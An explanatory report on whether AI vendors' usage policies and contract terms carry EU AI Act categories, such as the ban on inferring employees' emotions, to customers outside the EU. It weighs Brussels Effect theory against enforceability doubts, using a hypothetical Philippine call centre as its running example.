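# Do vendors' contract terms spread AI regulation beyond its jurisdiction?

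## Background: how a law's categories get into a private contract

Vendor terms are the standard documents under which a company supplies software or an AI model. They include terms of service, data processing agreements, sometimes a model licence, and usually a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. The vendor writes them, and most customers accept them with a click. Some of these documents repeat categories defined in legislation. For example, a usage policy may forbid "social scoring", which the European Union's AI Act defines and bans, and the same policy may govern customers in Manila or Lagos, where the Act does not apply. Whether such clauses extend a law to people outside its reach is disputed, and part of the dispute is over what counts as extending it.

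A statute binds the people over whom a legislature has authority and usually states its own limits, while a contract binds whoever agrees to it. A Californian company can therefore write one set of terms with EU law in mind and offer it worldwide. A customer in Manila who accepts those terms promises the company, often under the law of a US state, not to do what they prohibit. No European authority can fine the customer for breaking that promise, but the vendor can close the account or, in principle, sue. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for the wider pattern in which EU rules spread through firms' worldwide practice.

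### The laws behind the clauses

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 forbids some practices outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a non-binding interpretation, set out the original eight:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting their age, disability or social situation
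- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- building face databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion
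- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added two more, covering AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

Annex III, by contrast, lists uses that the Act permits under conditions. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Companies that make or use these "high-risk" systems will have to test them, document them and provide human oversight. A vendor that forbids its customers to use a model for hiring therefore goes further than the Act, which only regulates that use.

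The amending regulation also moved several dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5, the original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, the two bans added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU product-safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Late technical standards are one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Article 5 already applies, but the Annex III duties are still a year away, so a vendor whose contract already restricts Annex III uses is doing so before any legal duty applies. Authorities have had power to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of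 worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted, a year after Article 5's bans took effect, that no authority had announced any action under them.

Article 2 sets out who the Act covers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026. The Act covers providers, meaning companies that develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, wherever they are based. It covers deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems in their work, if they are in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

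The Act's rule on AI output used in the EU is broad, and its limits are unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) notes that a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article uses materially different words. If intention does not matter, the Act could cover a company in Texas because a customer forwarded an AI-generated report to Lyon.

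The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies more narrowly to outsiders. It covers a body with no EU establishment only when that body offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. But it is also designed to work through contracts. Article 28 requires a contract, the data processing agreement (DPA), between a body that decides how personal data is used and any supplier that handles the data on its behalf. It also prescribes much of the contract's content, including a duty on the supplier to bind its subcontractors to the same terms. For transfers out of the EU, the Commission has published standard contractual clauses (SCCs), ready-made text that the sender and recipient can sign.

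Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology, and sanctions forbid dealings with listed people, companies and countries. US export rules are unusual because they can still apply to US-origin software after it leaves the country, even when one foreign company passes it to another. A clause in which a customer in Jakarta promises not to re-export the software may therefore only restate a duty the customer already had.

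### A call centre in the Philippines

Suppose a company runs a call centre in Cebu, and its staff and everyone they speak to are in the Philippines. Management wants to use a US vendor's model to score the agents' emotions from the sound of their voices.

In the EU this would clearly violate the emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f). *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives almost exactly this case as its example of the ban: call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, but performance scoring does not qualify. The regulator reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data such as a voice or a face, so it probably would not cover software that guessed at mood from typed messages. The ban does not cover customers' emotions either, according to WSGR Data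 Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

None of this applies to the operator in Cebu, which is a deployer but is not in the Union. Its scores go to supervisors in the same building, so nobody uses the output in the Union, and the affected workers are not there either. The vendor may well sell in Europe and be subject to the Act for what it sells there, but supplying a customer in Cebu puts nothing on the EU market. The answer could change if the call centre worked for an Irish insurer and sent it the scores, because the output would then be used in the Union. The GDPR does not cover the operator either, since the operator neither serves nor monitors anyone in the EU. US export rules may still apply to the model in the Philippines, but they govern destinations, recipients and uses such as weapons, not how an employer treats its staff.

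Local law leaves the plan mostly open. The country note on the Philippines from PAI Platform finds no dedicated AI statute there, though Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) counted about 40 House bills and 7 Senate bills in June. An Inquirer opinion piece, *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, argues that the labour department should govern algorithmic management of workers and criticises the pending bills for not empowering agencies of that kind to act. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 applies to recordings of employees, so the operator would need a lawful ground for the processing, and would have to tell its staff and keep the processing proportionate. A complaint to the privacy commission might succeed on particular facts, but this protection falls far short of a ban on the whole practice.

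So if any rule forbids emotion scoring as such in this call centre, the vendor's contract is the only place it could come from.

### Why a clause is there

Sometimes the law requires the contract, as GDPR Article 28(3) clearly does. Article 25(4) of the AI Act similarly requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply models, tools or components for it, specifying the information, technical access and help that the maker needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But Article 25(4) cannot explain why a vendor's current terms ban emotion scoring, because it requires no list of forbidden uses and, like the other high-risk rules, does not start to apply until December 2027.

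Vendors' wish to limit their own liability better explains why the Act's categories appear in their contracts. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as whatever the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a vendor shapes its legal position partly by what it writes. For example, a customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and Article 25(2) then requires the original vendor to hand over documentation and give technical access. The vendor has no such duty if it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

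Vendors are under less pressure to write the Article 5 bans into their contracts. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited practices in their terms, and Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* gives the same reading of the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and such an exclusion does not protect the customer, because the guidelines apply the emotion ban to an employer whether or not the vendor's terms excluded that use. The clause therefore adds little to an employer's existing obligations inside the EU, but in Cebu it would be the only source of the ban.

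Because of the rule about output, a vendor writing for this reason has a motive to include Cebu. It can seldom see where its customers send their results, and a worldwide ban covers the cases it cannot see. But Conventus Law advises preparing the documents and safeguards for customers *in the EU*, and a vendor that took this literally would not restrict the Philippine operator.

The third reason is that drafters copy templates. A start-up with no European customers may publish a DPA that cites GDPR article numbers because that was the template available. Such a DPA is evidence of drafting habits, but only weak evidence of legal pressure from the EU.

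A vendor's reason for including a clause affects how the vendor is likely to apply it. The vendor can limit a legally required clause to cases the law covers. It may drop a protective clause when the risk passes, and it may never think of enforcing a copied one. It is rarely clear from the text alone why a clause was included, and there can be more than one reason.

### Imported categories and clauses that import nothing

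Nearly every contract has a compliance-with-law clause, which requires the customer to comply with all applicable laws. The clause adds no foreign rules, since the call centre in Cebu must obey Philippine law whether or not the contract requires it.

An imported category is a type of conduct or use that a statute defines and a private contract repeats. For example, a contract might say, "Customers may not use the service to infer the emotions of employees." This term bans the conduct whether or not the customer's own law does, so it binds a customer in the Philippines just as it binds one in Germany.

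Some wording can be read either way. A clause might forbid "any practice prohibited under Article 5 of the AI Act". On one reading, it covers every practice that Article 5 describes, and the call centre must give up its plan. On another, it covers only what Article 5 prohibits for that customer, so it wouldn't affect the call centre in Cebu. A clause can also copy a category inaccurately. If a vendor bans "emotion recognition" without limiting the ban to the workplace, the ban also covers scoring customers' moods, which Article 5 allows. If the vendor includes the workplace limit but omits the safety exception, the ban is still stricter than Article 5.

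### Five tests

The claim that vendor terms extend the AI Act to the Philippines combines several claims, which need separating because a clause can support one but not another.

1. *Does the clause contain the category?* The terms must name the conduct, as the statute does, and go beyond a general duty to obey the law.

2. *Does it cover users abroad?* A vendor can write the category out in full and then confine it to customers in the EU, or publish separate terms for each region. In that case the emotion ban is there on the page and the operator in Cebu has not agreed to it.

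3. *Does it survive being passed on?* Many businesses never deal with the company that made the model. The call centre might buy its software from a firm in Manila that built a product on the US model. The developer's worldwide terms bind the Manila firm. They reach the call centre only if the developer included a pass-on clause, which obliges customers to impose the same restrictions on their own customers, and if the Manila firm then did so. A direct customer skips this test.

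4. *Does it change conduct?* An operator can be bound by a clause and never read it, or read it and carry on because the vendor has no way of noticing. It can also move to a vendor with looser terms, or to an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines. And a clause changes nothing for an operator that had no wish to score emotions in the first place.

5. *Is the clause the cause of the change?* The call centre might drop its plan because agents threatened to quit, or because the scores turned out to be useless. There is a further link to check when the claim concerns a statute's influence, since the vendor may have had its own reasons for the clause. A ban on child sexual abuse material is the obvious case. Article 5 has covered such material only since December 2026, and vendors had ample reason to forbid it before then.

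The later tests need evidence that is harder to collect. Anyone with the documents can settle the first two tests by reading them. The third requires comparing contracts along a supply chain, and many of those contracts are private. The last two require finding out what users did and what they would have done without the clause.

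## The case that vendor terms carry regulation abroad

The argument that EU law can reach the call centre in Cebu through a contract starts from the vendor's costs and does not require that anyone in Brussels intended it. Anu Bradford made the general argument in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and condensed it in *Exporting Standards* (2014). When a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than a different rule in each market, that rule spreads without a treaty and without foreign governments adopting it. In her account, companies would often prefer another rule but find it rational to adjust.

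### Bradford's five conditions

A foreign company will adapt to a jurisdiction's rules only if access to its market is worth more than the cost of adapting. The market therefore has to be large, and the company has to sell enough there. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little impact on US manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers produced. Large US AI vendors are in a similar position to the Korean and Japanese manufacturers. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, calls US firms the leading suppliers of both AI models and AI systems to the EU.

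The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. It must prefer strict rules, because a company that satisfies the strictest regulator usually satisfies the others too. And its rules must apply to something that cannot move away, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Traders can shift business out of a country that taxes financial transactions, but European consumers stay in Europe, and companies that sell to them must meet European rules.

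These four conditions explain why a foreign company obeys EU rules in the EU, but only the fifth, non-divisibility, explains why it would follow them elsewhere. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book, Bradford (2021) called this condition analytically the most important in the theory. A company's conduct is non-divisible when it cannot keep different standards for different markets, or would lose money by doing so. The reason is often cost. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever they were sold. Google's reason was technical, since it had difficulty isolating its European data and so changed its practices worldwide. Bradford's example of legal non-divisibility is mergers, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In 2001 the European Commission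 blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which stopped the deal everywhere even though US authorities had cleared it.

Bradford also explains that the effect should not appear when customising is cheap, because companies will then customise. For example, film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and multinational employers pay different minimum wages in different countries because a single global wage would save them very little.

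### One contract for the world

A merger is legally non-divisible, but a vendor can publish one usage policy for Germany and another for the Philippines. The argument has to be that the vendor cannot keep the two groups of customers apart in practice, so Bradford's account of genetically modified crops is a closer parallel. US farmers could in principle grow EU-approved varieties for export and other varieties for the home market. But pollen drifts between fields, and the two crops need separate equipment, storage and shipping, so some farmers grow only what the EU has approved.

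AI output crosses borders in a similar way, and a vendor can seldom see whether emotion scores produced in Cebu end up with a client in Dublin. Banning emotion scoring for every customer removes the need to track where the scores go.

Costs also favor a single worldwide policy. A second policy takes little time to write, but someone then has to decide which one governs a customer with offices in Manila and Madrid, and the vendor's reviewers have to apply both. The vendor weighs this differentiation cost, the cost of treating customers in different jurisdictions differently, against the sales it loses by banning a use where that use is legal. For emotion scoring of employees, those lost sales are probably small, so even a modest differentiation cost could outweigh them. By the same reasoning, the effect should be much weaker for hiring or credit assessment, where many customers would pay for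 a use that the Act regulates but does not ban.

Reputation may matter as well. Bradford said in the 2021 interview that some companies could follow different rules in different markets but choose not to, because they want a uniform global brand or cannot risk signalling to other customers that they look after Europeans better. A policy that protected German call-centre workers from emotion scoring but expressly left out Filipino ones would be hard to defend in public. There are GDPR precedents too. Microsoft extended its GDPR terms to customers worldwide, and the legal scholars Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler have studied the spread of GDPR clauses into American contracts.

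### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act two years before it entered into force. They worked from the Commission's proposal, so their claims about companies were forecasts. They expected a company that had already built a compliant product for the EU to sell the same product elsewhere when a separate, non-compliant version would cost more than it was worth. Some requirements affect choices that developers make early on, so a company that wants two versions may have to split the product at that stage and maintain two sets of software.

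They thought worldwide compliance was most likely among large US technology companies with high-risk systems, a category they estimated at 5–15% of the EU AI market. Medical devices, some worker-management systems and some legal software were strong candidates. The requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity were also strong candidates. Credit scoring and government uses were weaker candidates because their markets are more regional. They also suggested that developers of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, might want those products to meet EU requirements by default.

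Siegmann and Anderljung gave the Act's prohibitions, which are the source of categories such as social scoring, only a small chance of affecting products abroad. But they were mainly forecasting product design. Redesigning a product for every market takes engineering time and may make it less useful, whereas a vendor can ban a use by adding a sentence to its policy. Someone who holds the contract view can therefore accept their estimate for products and still expect the prohibitions to spread through vendor terms. However, a vendor can also add a sentence limiting the ban to Europe, so much depends on whether it can tell where its customers' output goes.

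Nobody can check most of the forecast until the high-risk requirements at its centre apply. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, judged it too early for an empirical verdict and thought the politics had become less favourable, with the Trump administration pushing back against EU digital rules. Governments have been slow to copy the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identified two AI laws in Peru that echo the Act and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. This slowness matters less for the contract argument, which is about places where no such law exists.

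The evidence on companies since 2022 is mixed. According to Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with elements of the EU's code of practice for AI, and keeping access to the European market was a motive. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. Providers that do not follow a rule for the models they offer in Europe are unlikely to apply it elsewhere.

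### Private contracts as regulation

Contracts can also regulate without any statute behind them. In *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, Vandenbergh (2007) searched the public statements of 74 firms, the largest in eight retail and industrial sectors, for environmental requirements on suppliers. He found them at 53% of the firms, which together made more than 78% of the group's $2.8 trillion in sales. A factory in a country with weak pollution law may therefore have to meet a standard that a foreign retailer wrote into its purchasing terms. Vandenbergh calls this governance because the contracts serve the purposes of environmental regulation and restrain firms as a regulator would. Maurer, in *The New Self-Governance*, similarly attributes almost all effective industry self-governance since the 1980s, in fields from coffee to artificial DNA, to large companies' leverage over their worldwide supply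 chains.

Vandenbergh also cites Ronald Mitchell's research on oil tankers as an example of private parties enforcing a rule that states could not. Ship operators largely failed to comply with treaty limits on the oil they discharged with ballast water. They complied far more with a requirement to install pollution-control equipment, partly because insurers and the societies that certify ships could refuse the papers a tanker needed to trade. An AI vendor that runs the model on its own servers can similarly withhold access to it from an operator that breaches the vendor's terms, if the vendor can detect the breach.

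The comparison with supply chains has weaknesses, though. Wal-Mart's suppliers obey to keep it as a buyer, whereas an AI vendor is the seller and may lose customers to a competitor if its terms are strict, so its leverage depends on how hard its model is to replace. Vandenbergh also saw little sign that the requirements reached beyond the first tier of suppliers. Ford, for example, only encouraged its suppliers to pass them on.

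Vandenbergh's reading of actual contracts fits the position even less well. US listed companies filed 52 supply agreements with the securities regulator in the last quarter of 2001, and 11 of them had environmental terms. The most common term, found in seven of the 11, required compliance with environmental law, and only two agreements demanded more than the law did. None of the agreements had an importer in a developed country imposing environmental requirements on a firm in a developing one, although Vandenbergh thought from other evidence that this was happening.

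### Why clauses stay, and who applies them

Boilerplate, the standard text that lawyers reuse from one contract to the next, tends to stay in place once added. A vendor adds a clause when its legal department is worried about a new law. To remove it, someone has to notice it, work out why it is there, and accept the blame if a customer later does what it used to prohibit, all for little credit. In the meantime, customers may have repeated the wording in their own terms, and other vendors may have copied the whole document.

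Companies can be quick to copy a competitor's supplier rules. Home Depot adopted environmental requirements for its suppliers only after hundreds of protests, but campaigners reportedly persuaded its competitor Lowe's with two phone calls.

The postponement of the Annex III duties can be used to test for inertia. A vendor that followed its legal duties closely had a reason in 2026 to relax its restrictions on high-risk uses until December 2027. If inertia is strong, the vendor will have left them in place. But inertia can also keep vendor terms from spreading regulation. A vendor whose policy predates the Act may never add the Act's categories, and if a clause survives only because nobody looks at it, probably nobody enforces it either.

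Compliance staff are the other channel. A company that sells in Europe hires or trains people who know the AI Act's categories. They help write the usage policy, brief the sales team and answer customers' questions, and they are likely to give everyone answers based on the Act, including a customer in Manila who asks about emotion scoring. The customer's own compliance officer may refuse a tool whose terms forbid the intended use, even if the vendor would never have checked how it was used.

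It is plausible that employees' personal norms lead firms to impose requirements on their suppliers, but the evidence is indirect. Vandenbergh cites research suggesting that top managers' personal norms substantially influence a firm's environmental conduct, and he notes that the chief executive's own views were among Wal-Mart's motives. He also points out that large firms adopted supplier requirements more often than small ones, a pattern that employees' norms do not clearly explain.

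### What corporate disclosures show

The newest figures supporting this position come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, which covers almost 3,000 companies and is the dataset behind *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Foundation and UNESCO. According to Hajdari, 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and the Foundation regards this as evidence of a Brussels Effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the figure to argue that global companies find it safer to adopt the Act as a single benchmark than to run separate systems for each market.

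The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the 2,973 companies publicly claim to follow a formal AI governance framework, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, refer to the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 are non-EU companies, which is 3% of the whole sample, and some 34 of the 96 are American. The Foundation itself called the effect "not yet broad-based".

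A company's headquarters are also a poor guide to whether the Act applies to it. Hajdari's article first says that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later notes that non-EU firms can face the same binding obligations as EU ones. A Californian company that sells AI software in France may cite the Act simply because it has to comply there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates this direct extraterritorial duty from the other kinds of "Brussels effect", which is sensible, because compliance with a binding law is not evidence of the law's spread. Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, and the North American ones are largely technology and healthcare firms with substantial European business. That pattern fits Bradford's theory, but it would also appear if these companies were only meeting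 their legal duties in Europe.

A citation is even weaker evidence about contracts. In a disclosure, a company describes itself to investors and the public, and its customers promise nothing. It can cite the Act there and still have terms of service that contain only a compliance-with-law clause. Companies can also impose requirements that they leave out of their disclosures. Vandenbergh checked the annual reports that 41 of his firms filed with the US securities regulator and found a supplier requirement disclosed only in Wal-Mart's, although many firms described such requirements on their websites. A citation does show that somebody in the company knows the Act and thinks it worth mentioning, which makes the company more likely to write a clause based on it. But even companies with good disclosures may do little in practice. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies in the dataset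 conduct no AI impact assessments.

### What the position predicts

If vendor terms carry regulation abroad, usage policies should name categories that come from the AI Act, such as social scoring or inferring employees' emotions. This first test should be easy to pass, because a vendor can add a category with little effort.

On the second test, coverage of users abroad, the argument about non-divisible contracts predicts one policy for all customers, with few regional exceptions. Under Bradford's own limit on the argument, vendors would be expected to confine the restriction to Europe if they can locate both the customer and the output at little cost, or if a worldwide ban would lose them substantial revenue. If vendors commonly do so even for the Article 5 practices, where the lost sales are small, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

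The prediction about passing restrictions on is less definite. A vendor that worries about its output reaching Europe has a reason to bind its customers' customers, because a Manila software firm's clients can send scores there as easily as the firm can. Large vendors should therefore have pass-on clauses. But Vandenbergh's findings on second-tier suppliers suggest that the Manila firm often will not repeat the restriction in its own contracts.

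If vendor terms carry regulation abroad, some operators who wanted to score emotions will give up the plan, either because the vendor cuts them off or because their own lawyers read the terms first. The effect should be strongest where the operator depends on one vendor's hosted model and should disappear where it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

The fifth test is whether the Act caused these clauses. If it did, vendors with large European sales should have them more often than similar vendors with no European sales. The clauses should also have appeared after the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, in wording close to the statute's. Social scoring is a good category to check, because a US vendor has few obvious reasons of its own to mention it.

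## The case that they do not

Critics can make three objections to the contract argument, each of which can stand even if the others fail. Vendors may apply the AI Act's categories only to their European customers. They may publish the categories worldwide without changing what anybody does. Or a clause may stop the call centre in Cebu from scoring its agents' emotions but carry over so little of the Act that it should not count as spreading regulation.

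### Online terms can stop at the border

Companies sometimes follow a strict law in places where it does not apply. An older American name for this pattern is the "California effect," after the state's car-emission rules. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, a 2022 law review article, Frankenreiter distinguishes the reasons a company might do this. He imagines a company that sells widgets in two countries, one that requires steel and one that also allows cheaper plastic. The effect is cost-based if the company sells only steel widgets because making both kinds would cost more, even though some customers would rather have paid less for plastic. But the company might also sell steel everywhere because enough customers want it, or because it hopes to look responsible and keep other governments from regulating it.

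The difference matters because a company that chose the strict standard can drop it more easily than one that would lose money by selling different versions in different markets. If a vendor bans emotion scoring worldwide to improve its image, EU law may have prompted the ban, but it doesn't force the vendor to keep it in Cebu. The vendor may drop the ban there when it stops caring about that image.

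Cost is also an unlikely reason for the largest vendors to adopt one global policy. In Frankenreiter's account, a company applies the strict rule everywhere only if the savings from treating customers alike exceed the expense of complying where no law requires it. That expense usually grows with the number of customers in lenient countries, so, other things being equal, small companies should apply the strict rule everywhere more often than big ones. Siegmann and Anderljung forecast nearly the reverse, that large US technology companies would be the most likely to do so. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter adds that most other companies can easily overcome the technical hurdles to treating customers differently by country, so these hurdles hardly affect Google and Facebook.

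He expects online services generally to save little from uniformity. Websites can usually tell which country a visitor is in, and a delivery address or credit card often settles the doubtful cases. Governments also mostly leave a service alone if it takes proper steps to keep their residents out. Contract rights are particularly easy to divide, because a company that must offer a warranty in one country can limit the warranty to that country. A company can also vary its usage policy by country with a few extra words, without needing a second production line.

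Crum makes a similar argument about AI products. Internet platforms are hard to split by country because their users depend on one shared network, but he compares AI applications to plug-ins that a customer can replace. Software developers and carmakers adapt the underlying models to particular uses and can also adapt them to particular countries. Prohibited products may be the easiest to divide by country, since a company can withdraw its emotion-scoring software from Europe and still sell it in Asia.

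A company can use the same terms worldwide and still treat users differently by region. Frankenreiter gives the example of Facebook, which had one global privacy policy but turned on facial recognition automatically only for users outside the EU. An AI vendor could likewise ban emotion scoring everywhere but check only European accounts for it.

Frankenreiter tested his theory on the privacy policies of almost 700 websites and found that most treated EU and US consumers differently. He concentrated on rights such as having one's data deleted, and defenders of the contract argument can answer that such rights differ from a ban on what customers may do. A deletion right costs the company money whenever a customer uses it, so the company has a continuing reason to limit it to Europe. A vendor that bans emotion scoring loses only some sales, probably few.

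The AI Act's rule on output also weakens the point about location, because blocking European visitors does not stop a customer's results from being used in Dublin. Frankenreiter concedes that it is harder for companies to limit changes in a site's structure or design to one region. A vendor that trains its model to refuse emotion scoring builds the refusal into the product, and a second model without it would cost far more than a second policy.

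The evidence on wording is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers still follow GDPR terminology, while the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act explicitly, and only in a supplementary document. But a list of forbidden uses normally belongs in a usage policy, so its absence from privacy documents is weak evidence that the Act has not influenced vendors' terms.

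### Terms that nobody enforces

A worldwide clause may also have no effect. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that the restrictions AI companies attach to their models would be hard to enforce in court. A software licence is usually enforceable because users need the owner's permission to copy the software and lose that permission if they break the conditions. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably covers neither a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) nor its output, so the vendor has little permission to withdraw.

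A vendor can sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a model's output online, other people can get it without agreeing to the vendor's terms. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that restrict the copying of material that copyright doesn't protect.

The companies' behaviour fits this analysis. Licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost universally forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, yet many people have used the models to do so. One licence that Henderson and Lemley quote, which anyone in the world could accept, also bans exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group because of its age or its social, physical or mental characteristics. That ban is close to one of the AI Act's prohibitions. When they wrote, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court over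 such terms. Meta did send takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model, but gave up as copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests.

Henderson and Lemley also doubt that vendors want a court ruling. Many vendors trained their models on data scraped from websites, possibly in breach of the sites' terms, so a judgment that strengthened online terms could hurt them. Henderson and Lemley think vendors are more likely to enforce the clauses that protect them from competitors than the clauses on responsible use. Customers also can't infer what the terms forbid from how a model behaves. Some policies prohibit unsupervised professional advice, yet the models didn't refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice.

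If the call centre in Cebu has an account with the vendor, the vendor can close it, but it must first detect the scoring, which means monitoring recordings of staff that may be confidential. If the call centre downloaded an open-weight model instead, the vendor's legal case would be uncertain even if it found out.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that researchers still question whether usage policies work in practice and whether anyone can enforce them. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid, and warn policymakers against relying on private terms to do so.

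Much of the reply comes from Henderson and Lemley's own article. A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer without going to court. OpenAI, for example, cited its usage policies when it banned the developer of a bot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A corporate customer may also give up a forbidden use to avoid a lawsuit that it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Machine-learning researchers seem to feel this strongly. Some call it "stealing" to train a model on a competitor's output in breach of the competitor's terms, and one prominent researcher reportedly left Google over the practice.

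In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose, among other reforms, penalties for the cumulative use of unenforceable terms. Penalising companies for such terms would have little point if the terms did not influence the people who accept them.

The legal case is also less one-sided for a clause like the emotion ban. Henderson and Lemley allow that narrow, specific terms may survive a challenge if they have little to do with copying. A ban on scoring employees' emotions is one of the better candidates, because it restricts how a business treats its staff and has nothing to do with copying. *Putting GenAI on Notice* is more favourable to online terms generally. It argues that a website's ban on scraping binds a company whose bot has collected the pages containing the ban, because the company then has actual notice of it. A call centre that clicked "I agree"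 has at least as much notice of its vendor's terms.

This reply does not settle whose conduct the terms change. Henderson and Lemley worry that terms may deter honest researchers from testing models while doing little to stop people acting in bad faith. Similarly, the operator most likely to obey a ban on emotion recognition may be one whose managers already disliked the idea of using it.

### A ban without the institutions behind it

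Even if the operator in Cebu reads the clause and drops its plan, a critic can still deny that EU regulation has reached the Philippines. In Lyon, an authority can fine an employer that scores its agents' emotions, but the employer can also rely on the Act's exceptions and go to court. In Cebu, the restriction is only a clause the vendor wrote. The agents there did not sign the contract, have probably never seen it, and generally cannot make the vendor enforce it. The vendor can overlook a breach by a large customer or delete the clause next month.

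The operator also loses procedural protections. Crum describes enforcement under the Act as a gradual process in which the authority identifies a risk and the company can respond and fix the problem before any punishment. A vendor that wrongly closes an account owes the customer only the appeal its terms provide, plus whatever local law adds.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study with evidence from four African countries, distinguishes "legal applicability", meaning that the Act covers an organisation, from "contractual exposure", meaning that a client, supplier or parent company has passed on some requirements by agreement. A clause does not by itself subject the organisation to every duty in the Act. The Cebu operator would have only contractual exposure, and only to one prohibition.

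Crum's reading of the Act suggests that a usage policy can copy little of it. He counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles as specifically about high-risk systems and only one as directly about prohibited ones. Most of the Act sets up procedures, such as risk management, self-assessment and supervision by national authorities, and leaves the detailed standards for later. Its main concrete rules are the prohibitions in Article 5, which Crum thinks other governments may well copy. A vendor can also copy these prohibitions into its terms of service, but it cannot create a supervisory authority that way.

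Looking beyond contracts, Crum contrasts the Brussels Effect with "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, jurisdictions that face a common problem without knowing which rules will work each try their own approach, watch the results elsewhere and borrow selectively. On this account the EU learns from other regulators as much as it teaches them. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, reached a related conclusion about data protection from case studies of Japan and the United States. He found that EU rules spread through negotiations over data transfers, and because other countries liked the EU's model and found it easy to adopt.

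Both writers are concerned with governments, so even if they are right, vendors could still spread EU categories by contract. But their accounts make it harder to identify the source of a contract term. A vendor that bans social scoring may have taken the idea from a discussion among regulators, researchers and companies in many countries, so similar wording alone would not prove that it came from the AI Act.

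Crum also discusses Almada and Radu, who argued in 2024 that the Act could have a "Brussels side-effect". The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but it relies on methods from product-safety law. Those methods suit hazards whose likelihood and severity an engineer can estimate, such as a failing brake, much better than they suit damage to dignity or democratic debate. If the Act became the world's standard, its weaknesses would spread with it, and the values the EU meant to export might end up less protected.

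This argument also applies beyond contracts, because the fault lies in the Act itself and could spread through foreign legislation or products built to EU standards. A vendor's paraphrase could make the problem worse if customers treated a short list of forbidden uses as a full account of what they owe the people affected. But the argument is weaker against the emotion ban than against the high-risk rules, because Article 5 forbids the practice without requiring anyone to calculate its risk.

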